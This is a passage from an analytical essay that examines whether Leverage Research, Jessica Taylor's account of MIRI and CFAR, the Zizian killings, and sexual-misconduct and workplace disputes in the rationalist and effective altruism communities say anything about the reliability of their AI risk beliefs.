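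The complaint is fair, because if outsiders treat unhappy members as witnesses and happy ones as victims, no testimony could count in Leverage's favour. Brennan heard that some research groups were much worse than others, which fits both kinds of report. It is unclear how many people had each kind of experience.

AI was mostly in the background at Leverage, whose theories were about the mind. The anonymous former employee describes its stated mission as improving the world through social science. Curzi describes a plan to save the world in which "highly moldable young people" would turn themselves into copies of Elon Musk. Brennan thinks the researchers felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, and links such grandiosity to the enormous stakes that rationalists see in AI. The grandiosity could just as well have come from the researchers' belief that they were about to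 transform human psychology.

Leverage is weak evidence about the reliability of AI risk beliefs. It shows that people from the rationalist and effective altruism movements can talk one another into strange conclusions when no outsiders check their reasoning. But rationalists have argued about AI risk in public for decades, and the outsiders who attacked Leverage's Connection Theory included members of the same communities that worry about AI.

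### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

MIRI's whole purpose was to prevent an AI catastrophe, so Taylor's account bears much more directly on the AI beliefs.

Taylor worked at MIRI as a researcher from 2015 to 2017, having turned down a job at Google. She wrote her account in response to Curzi's account of Leverage, after someone remarked that established rationalist communities had excellent norms against the kind of thing Curzi described. Taylor thought this was "definitely false". She argues that most of what people found bad about Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

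According to Taylor, a prominent researcher was persuading people in early 2017 that AI would reach human level within 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's and CFAR's leaders moved towards shorter estimates too. That window runs from 2022 to 2032, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Taylor says MIRI also became much more secretive. Executives told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because even admitting to a secret project would reveal something. Researchers were instead supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put them in touch with colleagues on similar projects.

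Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close. She says people tried hard to change her mind and told her that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. They discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when such AI would arrive, saying that serious discussion of dates among rationalists would bring it sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed about the dates, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. Taylor later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question.

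She also describes a lot of "debugging", in which one person helps another find and remove mental obstacles. Curzi had written that people at Leverage debugged those below them and never their superiors. Taylor saw a similar hierarchy around MIRI and CFAR, where Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did much of the debugging. Taylor recalls Salamon worrying that a critic of the leaders was causing a MIRI colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took her to mean that the community needed to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon says she was worried about bias, because the critic lowered people's opinions and never raised them.

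In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode. She had been taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep problems at once. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, followed by severe depression. She writes that at least three other people in the immediate social circle also went into psychiatric institutions, though not all of them had worked for MIRI or CFAR.

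She thinks her work made the delusion more likely. For more than a year, people around her had urged her to consider that a blog post might help destroy the world, which made it easier to believe that her own thoughts could do it. Her second post from 2021, *Occupational Infohazards*, takes its title from the rationalist term for information that does harm when it spreads. In it she adds that her job required her to think about AI strategy, which at MIRI included the possibility that an AI might one day torture enormous numbers of people. Her colleagues considered this unlikely but bad enough to matter.

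Taylor doesn't regret joining MIRI. She did some of her best research there, and she doubts that Google or a university would have been better for her. She also warns against treating MIRI as uniquely bad, because she thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees too.

### Who or what was to blame

The best-known reply came from the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In a comment under Taylor's first post, he blamed a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become a harsh critic of it. Alexander wrote that Vassar's associates tried to free people from a corrupt society through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. In his view, most and perhaps all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with this circle or with the Zizians, and MIRI and CFAR were connected to the cases mainly because the circle recruited from the same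 social network. He also thought MIRI had done the right thing if it had urged Taylor to see a doctor and refused to take her talk of demons seriously.

Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. He added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disputed the account. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people in it, though he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started some of the ideas that spread there, which Vassar denied.

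In *Occupational Infohazards* Taylor answers that she was taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that her friends were in touch with him when they decided to send her to hospital. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew Vassar well said that he wasn't the main cause. A third person, who had barely spoken to Vassar, said that his own fixation on him was a trigger. Taylor also knows of at least two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without having much to do with Vassar or the Zizians' leader. She guesses, very uncertainly, that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI, each contributed more to her breakdown than Vassar did, but she puts more weight on how MIRI worked than on any one person.

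Readers on LessWrong largely sided with Alexander. Taylor reports that her first post's score fell from above 200 before his comment to 61 by the time she wrote her second post, when his comment had a score of 382. This could mean that the community punished a dissenter, or that readers felt she had left out something important. Yudkowsky was among those who found the omission misleading. The site's moderators were apparently worried about how such arguments went. With Taylor's agreement, they used the thread under her second post to test *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, which let readers rate a comment's quality separately from whether they agreed with it.

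Soares replied in that thread after checking that Taylor didn't mind. He was sorry about what she had been through and valued her research, but found many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Taylor had written that MIRI coerced her into seeing herself as dangerously powerful, but Soares remembered her misreading his views and feeling pressure to adopt them. Another commenter, a MIRI employee whose time there hadn't overlapped with Taylor's, thought the post gave readers a strong impression that didn't hold up under closer examination.

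Taylor conceded that she had got a fact wrong about another person's death, and said that nobody's memory of events years earlier is perfect. She also admitted that she had wanted to protect her friend Vassar, and that this probably made her write more like a lawyer.

None of these witnesses is neutral, and nobody can now separate the effects of the drugs, lost sleep, Vassar's ideas and MIRI's ideas, so her account is poor evidence that MIRI caused her illness. It is better evidence about how people around MIRI treated disagreement over AI, because she describes particular rules and conversations, and the people involved were able to reply. Another participant gave her some support on this, agreeing that something important had been lost at MIRI around 2017 despite expecting powerful AI to arrive much sooner than she did.

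In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez criticises the community's "blasé attitude" to psychosis and thinks that CFAR's leaders haven't responded appropriately. CFAR did hold an event where current and former staff tried to name whatever the organisation had kept hidden. Salamon described it as healing for those who came, but a former senior employee declined the invitation because he couldn't make himself believe he would be welcome or safe.

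### AI risk as a reason for secrecy

In Taylor's account, the belief in AI risk itself frightened people and gave them a reason not to talk, neither of which it did at Leverage.

The reason is understandable. Nearly everyone accepts that scientists shouldn't publish instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may feel the same about a method for building more powerful AI. A commenter on Taylor's first post pointed out that governments and military contractors also keep colleagues from discussing secret projects. But the blog post Taylor wanted to write contained an estimate of a date, which people could consider dangerous only if they supposed that talking about dates would itself speed up the research.

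Secrecy has drawbacks even when it is justified. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the EA Forum, lists some of the risks, including that closed research slows progress and that workers who see only their own part of a project lose sight of the overall goal. Taylor says she also couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information she needed was itself secret. Contractors with a security clearance face this problem too, but they can usually go home to friends who have nothing to do with the project, whereas Taylor spent most of her social life among rationalists.

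A rule against discussing dates for AI's arrival also harms a belief's reliability more than most kinds of secrecy do. If people who think AI is close discourage others from publishing estimates, doubters find it harder to change anyone's mind, and new recruits hear mainly from those who are worried. This is the strongest evidence from either case for the critics' view that the network's beliefs go unchecked, because the secrecy affected a belief about AI risk itself.

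But the rule had limited reach. Taylor published her own work on AI forecasting after she left, and rationalists now argue about dates in public. Brennan mentions *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress by a mostly rationalist team, which anyone can read and criticise. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published its internal policy on dangerous information, partly "to encourage accountability". Outsiders can judge the policy even if they can't see the information it covers.

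Some people in the community applied the term "infohazard" (dangerous information) well beyond AI. Taylor says the Zizians' leader told her the circumstances of a member's suicide only after Taylor promised to keep them secret as an infohazard. She now thinks the secrecy covered up what had happened, and accuses the wider community of being similarly reluctant to investigate such deaths. A commenter replied that only the Zizians had hidden anything in that case.

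### Groups with work in the outside world

Brennan's 2025 article comes closest to comparing these groups. Brennan interviewed ten people with links to groups that included Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that also harmed some of its members, and separately interviewed people who knew the early rationalist community. Brennan found it most useful to ask what daily life had been like. People from the worst groups remembered constant talk about psychology and each other, such as tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to eat the last chip. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house that also expected a lot of its members but turned out well, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job or helping someone immigrate.

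Brennan concludes from this that rationalist groups tend to stay healthy when their work involves the outside world, and to go wrong when they mainly discuss human psychology and their own relationships. Running a program shows whether it works, but discussion may never expose a mistaken theory about a housemate's hidden motives, especially if everyone in the room already accepts it.

Most interviewees blamed the beliefs for the harm, though they agreed that isolation made it worse. They disagreed with the common academic view that beliefs are secondary in abusive groups and that the main causes of harm are isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Former members may be well placed to know this, but they may also prefer to think that they were misled by an idea rather than a person.

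Brennan acknowledges some, but not all, of the limits of the article's method. Being a rationalist helped Brennan interview people who might have refused an ordinary reporter, but Brennan was also close to many of them. Interviews with ten people can't show how common such groups are, and Brennan chose the groups already knowing how they had turned out. The Zizians have no former members to interview, so Brennan calls the part about them speculative. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since people who are coping well are more likely to find jobs and finish projects.

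The comparison within Leverage is stronger than the one between houses, because the groups there shared a founder and a culture, and colleagues recognised at the time that the groups devoted to long debugging sessions were "cultier". Still, people weren't assigned to groups at random. Black Lotus had a very practical task, building a camp in the desert, where one member discovered he was good at running a team of a dozen people. The camp was harmful anyway, largely because of its leader. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others about talking to the objector, then send the one who agreed with him. An outside task evidently doesn't help much if one person controls which opinions people hear.

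CFAR fits the pattern better. It taught psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. Taylor complained mainly about how staff and friends treated one another, where there were no outside volunteers who could leave and say a technique didn't work.

MIRI's researchers worked on mathematics, which outsiders can check only if it is published. Taylor thinks MIRI put out far fewer good papers after 2017 and doubts that its private research was as good as its earlier public work. An effective altruist who had visited Leverage in 2014 blamed Leverage's failure on a lack of good outside feedback. The same concern had made this person pessimistic about AI safety research around 2015 and still made them sceptical of much of it in 2022.

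The concern applies most strongly to the prediction of a catastrophe. Researchers can test a safety technique on an existing model, but they can't test whether a future system will escape human control, so they rely more on argument. Brennan advises readers to put less trust in long, abstract chains of reasoning, particularly those that lead to the conclusion that nothing else matters. Some arguments about AI are of this kind. Brennan also suggests that before people accept something because all their friends believe it, they should work through the argument themselves or ask someone outside the group whom they didn't meet through it.

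## The Zizians: AI risk beliefs in a violent splinter group

The Zizians, a small group, are a more extreme case than Leverage or MIRI. Former members of those two organisations described breakdowns and lasting distress, but nobody has accused either organisation of killing anyone. By February 2026, seven people with ties to the Zizians were in jail, and prosecutors have charged several of them with murder.

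Outsiders coined the name "Zizians" for the people around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota moved to the Bay Area about a decade ago to work on AI risk, as many readers of Yudkowsky's essays did. She got to know people around MIRI and CFAR, turned against both organisations, and gathered followers, who tended to cut off their former friends. The break became public in November 2019, when members blockaded the CFAR reunion and police arrested them. Authorities allege that LaSota later faked her own death to escape the resulting charges, according to *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, a February 2026 wire report in The Independent.

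LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult (ABC7, *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents*, 2026). The group's membership is also unclear. According to Brennan, one of the men accused of murder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog.

### Six deaths or eight

Most news reports link six deaths to the group:

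- **November 2022, California.** A member dies during an attack on the group's landlord, who survives.
- **31 December 2022, Pennsylvania.** Someone shoots Richard and Rita Zajko in their home. Their daughter Michelle is a member of the group.
- **January 2025, California.** Someone kills the landlord, who was the main witness against the people accused of attacking him.
- **20 January 2025, Vermont.** A shootout during a traffic stop kills a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group.

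Members of the group are accused of killing four of the six people who died, none of whom belonged to the group. The other two were members, and Border Patrol agents shot one of them in Vermont. Some reports obscure this by referring to "six killings".

Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article on the partisan site The Post Millennial, puts the number of deaths at eight. The two deaths missing from the count of six may be suicides, since Jessica Taylor has written about the suicide of one member. In that case, the eight would include everyone whose death has some connection with the group. The count of six is safer because each of those deaths belongs to a known criminal case.

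### The court cases

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian article relaying coverage of a hearing in Baltimore on 12 November 2026. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, and could get up to 15 years in prison. In June a judge granted her lawyers' request for an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial. At the November hearing she asked to dismiss her court-appointed lawyer, and the judge warned her that this would be a big mistake. She will still represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

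Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and another member in rural Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. All three pleaded not guilty to state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. Ngo reports that the state case was suspended in August 2026. LaSota was also charged in Pennsylvania with obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents, and she missed her court dates after a judge lowered her bail.

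The cases over the deaths themselves stand as follows:

| Death | Who faces charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Member, California, 2022 | Two other members, over the attack on the landlord | Trial postponed several times by February 2026; a lawyer for one says his client is not guilty |
| Zajko's parents, Pennsylvania, 2022 | Michelle Zajko, with murder and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies killing them |
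| Landlord, California, 2025 | One alleged follower, with murder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Border Patrol agent, Vermont, 2025 | The driver of the stopped car, with murder | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |

None of these cases had gone to trial by February 2026. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the Vermont court held its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September.

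The evidence against Zajko is circumstantial. A neighbour's doorbell camera filmed two people getting out of a car near the house, and one of them called out "Mom". Shell casings from the scene matched casings from Zajko's home in Vermont. Investigators found a list in which she described mistakes such as leaving the casings behind. The district attorney is certain she was in the house and arranged the killings, but he does not know who was with her. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes him as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." Zajko says she is innocent and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself.

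Prosecutors and the defence disagree about how the Vermont shooting began. Prosecutors say the driver got out and fired at the agents without warning, and that the passenger tried to draw a gun. In a filing described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the driver's lawyer argues that the agents already knew the passenger's visa was valid. He says the shooting started only after they decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". Even on the defence's account, the shooting began during a confrontation with armed officers and had no obvious connection with AI.

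### What the group believed

News reports usually list the group's fear of AI alongside veganism, animal rights and gender identity. These beliefs have quite different effects, and most people who hold one of them reject the others.

The group, like the community it left, fears an AI catastrophe. Its veganism is more militant than most, and LaSota has kept to it in custody. Her lawyer told the court in October 2026 that she needed vegan meals for her health and religious convictions.

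The group also believed that a person's brain can contain two selves, one in each half. Members tried to reach each self separately through "hemispheric sleep", in which one half of the brain supposedly sleeps while the other stays awake. Brennan suspects that this practice impaired their reasoning, which would not be surprising if they lost much ordinary sleep because of it.

The remaining belief comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. One common approach compares the future consequences of each available act. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI worked on an alternative, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting a policy that others can predict. The two approaches can lead to different responses to threats.

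Suppose a blackmailer gains *G* if his victim pays, and loses *C* if the victim refuses and he carries out the threat. If he thinks the victim will pay with probability *p*, the threat is worth making only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. After he makes the threat, the victim may be better off paying. But if everyone knows that the victim never pays, *p* is zero and the blackmailer can only lose. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms for hostages reason similarly.

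The Zizians went further and held that one should always escalate when threatened. Suppose a blackmailer gains *G* = 10 if the victim pays and loses *C* = 5 if the victim refuses, and each is equally likely. His expected gain is 5 and his expected loss is 2.5, so he makes the threat. If escalation gives the victim a reputation for violence that raises *C* to 50, the blackmailer's expected loss rises to 25 and he leaves the victim alone.

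The policy works only if the other side knows about it and can be deterred by it. Border Patrol agents who have never met a driver cannot know how she has resolved to respond to threats. Police also don't behave like blackmailers, because they usually respond to gunfire by sending more officers. When deterrence fails, anyone who sticks to the policy has to fight an opponent who may be far stronger. The policy also doesn't define what counts as a threat, and an isolated, frightened group may see one in an ordinary quarrel with a landlord.

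### What led to the violence

Brennan makes the strongest claim for the decision theory as a cause of the violence. According to Brennan's interviewees and Brennan's own experience, the Zizians attacked their landlord and fired on officers because they believed in always escalating. Members had argued for the theory seriously and coherently long before anyone turned violent, and several acted when nobody was in a position to coerce them, including an alleged follower who had apparently done little more than read the blog.

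Brennan, however, calls this part of the article speculative. The old arguments are good evidence that members believed the theory, but weaker evidence that it determined what a particular person did, especially when the accused deny the crimes.

Other motives are possible in some of the cases. The landlord was due to testify against members of the group, and criminals without philosophical motives also kill witnesses. *Delaware County woman charged in 2022 New Years Eve shooting of parents* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the authorities had announced no motive when they charged Zajko in the Pennsylvania case. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged* (2026) describes an estrangement over Zajko's lifestyle. Hours before the shooting, her mother had texted her an apology for the rift. If Zajko is guilty, a rule about answering threats explains very little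 of what she did.

The rule fits the Vermont shootout best, since armed agents were trying to detain two people who also had guns. It may fit the first attack on the landlord too. In court filings, however, Zajko accuses the government of murdering the passenger in Vermont and framing the driver.

Neither Brennan nor the prosecutors trace any of the six deaths to the fear of AI. The fear may still have mattered indirectly, because it brought LaSota to the Bay Area and can make other considerations seem minor. Several of Brennan's interviewees worried about consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. One said that "something, something dead babies" can justify an awful lot, and by the same reasoning, preventing human extinction could justify even more.

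The same reasoning has led to harm without any mention of AI. The leader of Black Lotus, the abusive Burning Man camp, persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so any sacrifice they made to look after him seemed worthwhile.

### Acting on long chains of reasoning

Critics such as Max Read blame the habit of following an argument to a strange conclusion more than they blame any one belief.

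Brennan largely agrees about the danger and attributes it to a combination of two traits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even when this requires unusual or rule-breaking actions. Someone with only the first trait may hold alarming opinions but live quietly, while someone with both may act on a conclusion that nobody has tried out. Unlike people who do normal things, they can't rely on the experience of everyone who has done the same before.

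Long arguments are risky because small doubts add up. If an argument has eight steps, each 90% likely to be true given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 43% likely. Someone who examines the steps one at a time may find each one convincing and still be more likely wrong than right. The risk is greater for followers who trust a leader's reasoning, because they haven't checked any of the steps.

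A person who acts on such a conclusion also needs to consider what happens if it is false. Wearing a mask because of a mistaken argument does little harm, but shooting someone because of one cannot be undone. A 43% chance of being correct might be enough to justify wearing the mask but not the shooting.

Brennan points out that the same habit has served rationalists well. They were right about COVID-19 while others claimed that masks didn't work, and they were among the first to warn about AI. Their record on COVID-19 is fair evidence for the habit, but their AI warnings are weak evidence because critics dispute whether those warnings are correct.

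The case for an AI catastrophe can also be set out as a chain of steps in which developers build machines more capable than people, the machines pursue goals that conflict with ours, and nobody manages to stop them. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps is a useful check for anyone who finds the story obvious. But it can also understate the risk, because there may be other routes to a catastrophe that stay open even if one step in this chain fails.

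Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is not enough to justify violence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has a good reason to fund research or support regulation. To justify attacking someone, they would also have to believe that the attack would reduce the danger, that nothing less harmful would work, and that the backlash wouldn't make things worse. Each of these claims is doubtful, and most people who worry about AI reject them.

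### What a splinter group can show

Rationalists reply that they had already shut the group out, and the dates mostly support this. The confrontation at the reunion was three years before the first of the six deaths. Rationalists kept their distance from LaSota, whereas leaders of effective altruism moved closer to Bankman-Fried after hearing complaints about him.

The group is also tiny. The seven people in jail in early 2026 and the two dead members make nine. Judging whether a movement the size of the AI risk community should expect even one such group requires a comparison with other movements.

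Many people around the Zizians shared their fear of AI and never attacked anyone. The belief in always escalating, the theory of two selves and the extreme isolation were much less common, so they are better candidates for explaining the violence. The fear of AI helped to bring these people together and perhaps made their quarrels feel more important, but it doesn't explain why they became violent when others didn't.

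Some of what set the group apart came from the rationalist community. Its rule about threats is a crude extension of ideas that rationalist thinkers developed, and the community admires the willingness to act on arguments that LaSota's followers displayed in a horrifying form. This is a reason to be wary when rationalists say they have followed an argument to a startling conclusion and found it convincing. It supports the weak conclusion about AI risk beliefs, but the killings are not evidence about whether the steps of the argument for AI risk are true.

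## Sexual misconduct and workplace complaints: how they were handled

Complaints about sexual misconduct and bad employers come from much nearer the centre of the rationalist and EA communities than the Zizians, whom most rationalists avoided, and someone there usually has to decide how to handle them. Critics say the people who decide go easy on colleagues whose work seems important for humanity's future. If they put the mission ahead of complaints, they might also put it ahead of doubts about the mission itself, and AI risk beliefs would then go unchecked.

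### What women told TIME and Bloomberg

In February 2023 TIME published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the Bay Area. The reporters checked these accounts with other people involved, with friends the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. They did not name the accused men because women who had made accusations feared retaliation in a movement where a small number of people and organisations control the best jobs.

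Some of the accused had influence over careers. One woman said that a man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she then discovered that he expected her to stay at his home, where he made a sexual remark. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, described a dinner in 2018, when she was 22, at which a prominent man in her field argued for "pedophilic relationships". Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it.

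Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at EA conferences, said that men at informal gatherings pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. After one commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", she took it down.

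Bloomberg followed in March 2023 with an article based on interviews with eight women from rationalist, EA and AI safety circles. Five women told its reporter that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Joseph and Gopalakrishnan appear in both articles, so the two groups of women overlap and their numbers can't simply be added.

Bloomberg's article contains the more direct evidence about AI. One woman said that when she asked around about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. Another said that a prominent AI researcher had abused her. After she confronted him, she lost job offers and speaking invitations, and people told her that such allegations held back AI safety.

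These are the women's recollections, and readers can't tell who made the remarks or how many people agreed with them. Defenders of the community objected that many of the incidents were years old, that they had more to do with rationalists than with EA, and that Bloomberg had left out how the community dealt with them. The incidents' age matters little to the claim about excuses, which is about what people said when they heard of them.

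### A house in San Francisco

TIME's most detailed case took place in a shared house in San Francisco that regularly hosted EA events. A man and a woman led the house, and roughly a third of its residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. The female co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. According to both women, the other residents then turned against the co-leader.

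The man denied both allegations. He told TIME that his ex-girlfriend had made her allegation only months after a messy breakup, and that his co-leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house. Both women filed police reports. The police confirmed this but would not describe any steps they had taken.

The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One of them estimated that 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%. If a fraction *p* of people have done so, the chance that at least one of *n* housemates has is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The resident's figures fit this formula for about 31 housemates.

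The arithmetic is right but doesn't help with the decision. The residents needed to know how likely this particular man was to have done it, given that two women had accused him. Suppose a resident starts at 5% and thinks that a man who did it is 20 times as likely to face such accusations as a man who didn't. The odds go from 5:95 to 100:95, or slightly better than even. The figure of 20 is debatable, but leaving it out means ignoring the accusations.

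The residents then brought in a mediator, a product manager known in the community for handling such allegations. She held two or three video sessions. The female co-leader recalls the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The mediator says TIME's sources misrepresented her words. She explained that she often advises against involving the police because it can be unhelpful and retraumatising. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

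In another dispute, a woman claimed that a man had sexually coerced her, and the same mediator handled the claim while dating him. The mediator told TIME that she hadn't considered this an official mediation. She advised the man to see a coach about consent and recommended no other consequences. The woman says that friends began to cut her off soon afterwards in similarly worded messages. The mediator says she believes all the women and admits that she handled none of the cases perfectly.

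The house had no complaints procedure, so the residents had to find someone they knew to judge the complaint. Friendship and inexperience can explain much of what happened, even if beliefs about AI played no part. According to the ex-girlfriend, the accused man's "important career" came up in the conversations, but the article does not say whether anyone thought it was important for preventing an AI catastrophe.

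### Weighing a complaint against someone's work

Julia Wise, who has long handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, described her approach in a 2022 post that TIME quotes. She weighs the damage a false accusation would do to the accused against the danger to everyone else if she fails to act on a true one.

Let *p* be the probability that the complaint is true, *H* the harm to others from doing nothing if it is true, and *C* the harm to an innocent person from a ban. A ban is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *H* and *C* are both 10 and *p* is 60%, the two sides are 6 and 4, so the organisers should ban the accused person.

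Suppose the organisers also think that losing this person would damage their mission by *M*, whether or not he is guilty. If *M* is 5, the case against a ban rises from 4 to 9, and he stays. If *M* is greater than 10, he stays even when they are certain that he did it. Someone who believes that a colleague is helping to prevent human extinction could easily set *M* that high.

Wise's post, as TIME describes it, doesn't include a term like *M*, but the women in Bloomberg's article say that other people's reasoning did. Angela Pang, who told Bloomberg that someone in the community had assaulted her, recalled, "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough." The people around her had apparently judged the facts correctly, but they failed to act adequately.

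The reasoning is poor even for someone who cares only about the mission. *M* includes what the accused contributes but omits what the people he drives away would have contributed. Joseph, an AI researcher, has moved away from EA partly because of its treatment of women. If others do the same, or if talented newcomers hear such stories and stay out, keeping the accused may set back the work it was meant to protect.

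### Brent Dill and CFAR's panel

The best-documented case concerns Brent Dill, who led the Burning Man camp Black Lotus. He began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later.

Black Lotus borrowed many of its ideas from the role-playing game Mage: The Ascension. Brennan reports that members credited Dill with the deepest insight into these ideas, which gave him a lot of control. He also taught that people make all their choices for hidden selfish reasons. When someone outside the camp was popular or respected, he would point out or invent ways that person exploited others. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to learn to trust people again. The teaching would also have made outside warnings easy to dismiss, since Dill could always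 find a selfish motive behind them.

Dill attended workshops at CFAR and worked at three of its events as a volunteer or contractor. In a 2019 account, CFAR admits that some of its staff were his friends. Dill told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they understood as an unwanted offer of help. Staff who found him manipulative kept him out of some events but had no consistent policy.

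In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at a summer programme for high-school students. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. Other employees stepped in, but by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but still admitted him to other events.

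CFAR had meanwhile set up a panel, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, to advise on who could attend its events. It had three unpaid members, one of whom worked for CFAR. In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's told the panel that he had been abusive. In April the panel recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation.

The panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy, so the leaders followed its advice without knowing that anyone had alleged abuse. CFAR now thinks the leaders should have noticed that something was wrong, because the report repeated Dill's stories about himself and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release". The panel had not researched how to investigate abuse and had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners.

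In September 2018, three posts on Medium made the allegations public. According to Bloomberg, two of Dill's former partners, who were 19 and about half his age when they were with him, said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochism. The panel responded by emailing a summary of its investigation to a number of community members. In passages Bloomberg quotes, the panel described Dill as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy", said that he "should be seen as an ally" and credited him with "a sense of heroic responsibility". The email also named the person who had complained in confidence.

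Two days after the panel's email, following an outcry, CFAR apologised, provisionally banned Dill and disbanded the panel. In November it made the ban permanent after concluding that he had committed sexual abuse and "widespread manipulation".

CFAR became more candid over time. In its first apology, it said that the panel had not known of the behaviour in the posts when it advised against a ban, but in its 2019 account it admitted that the panel already had most of the information in the first post. Its two 2018 statements also did not mention that Dill had worked at CFAR's events or been friends with its staff. Some community members advised CFAR not to publish the fuller account because its length might suggest that CFAR was largely to blame for what Dill had done, but CFAR published it. It also introduced reference checks for staff and volunteers and made it easier for staff to veto an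 invitation. The employee who had asked for permission on Dill's behalf left.

Dill did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. In a blog post, *Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026), an associate claims that Dill "didn't do anything wrong" and that everyone who knows the facts accepts his version. The post doesn't give that version, so readers can't compare it with the accusations.

The panel's email shows that CFAR's mission affected a judgement about misconduct. The panel had to decide whether Dill was safe to have at events, and whether he shared CFAR's goals was irrelevant to that. However, the passages Bloomberg quotes don't mention AI, and they praise traits that rationalists admire in general. CFAR blames inattention to safety, weak procedures and Dill's skill at manipulating its staff. The staff's friendships with him probably made all three problems worse.

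### Nonlinear and its former employees

The community's most public workplace dispute involved Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects. Two former employees, known by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, had lived and travelled abroad with the founders. After leaving in 2022, they told people that they had been isolated and financially dependent, and that they feared retaliation if they spoke openly.

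The two women took their complaints to the Centre for Effective Altruism, among others, but asked it not to tell Nonlinear. The Centre's staff discussed a public post with them, but the women were unwilling to write one at the time. The Centre later stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. This was bad for both sides, since the women got no public hearing and Nonlinear lost opportunities without a fair chance to respond.

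Ben Pace managed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in the rationalist and AI safety communities. When two of Nonlinear's founders applied to visit in early 2023, he heard warnings about them. He wanted to post a one-paragraph notice in the office's chat, but the person who had raised the concerns thought this could lead to reprisals against Nonlinear's former employees. Pace writes in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023) that the same thing happened at almost every later step. He spent about 320 hours over six months on an inquiry he had expected to be easy.

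Pace had not known Alice or Chloe before and barely knew the founders, so friendship compromised him less than it did the judges in the other cases. But he felt an obligation to the two women. He published his findings on 7 September 2023, after both had consented in writing, and then paid them $5,000 each. He warned readers that much of his information came from a deliberate search for negative material.

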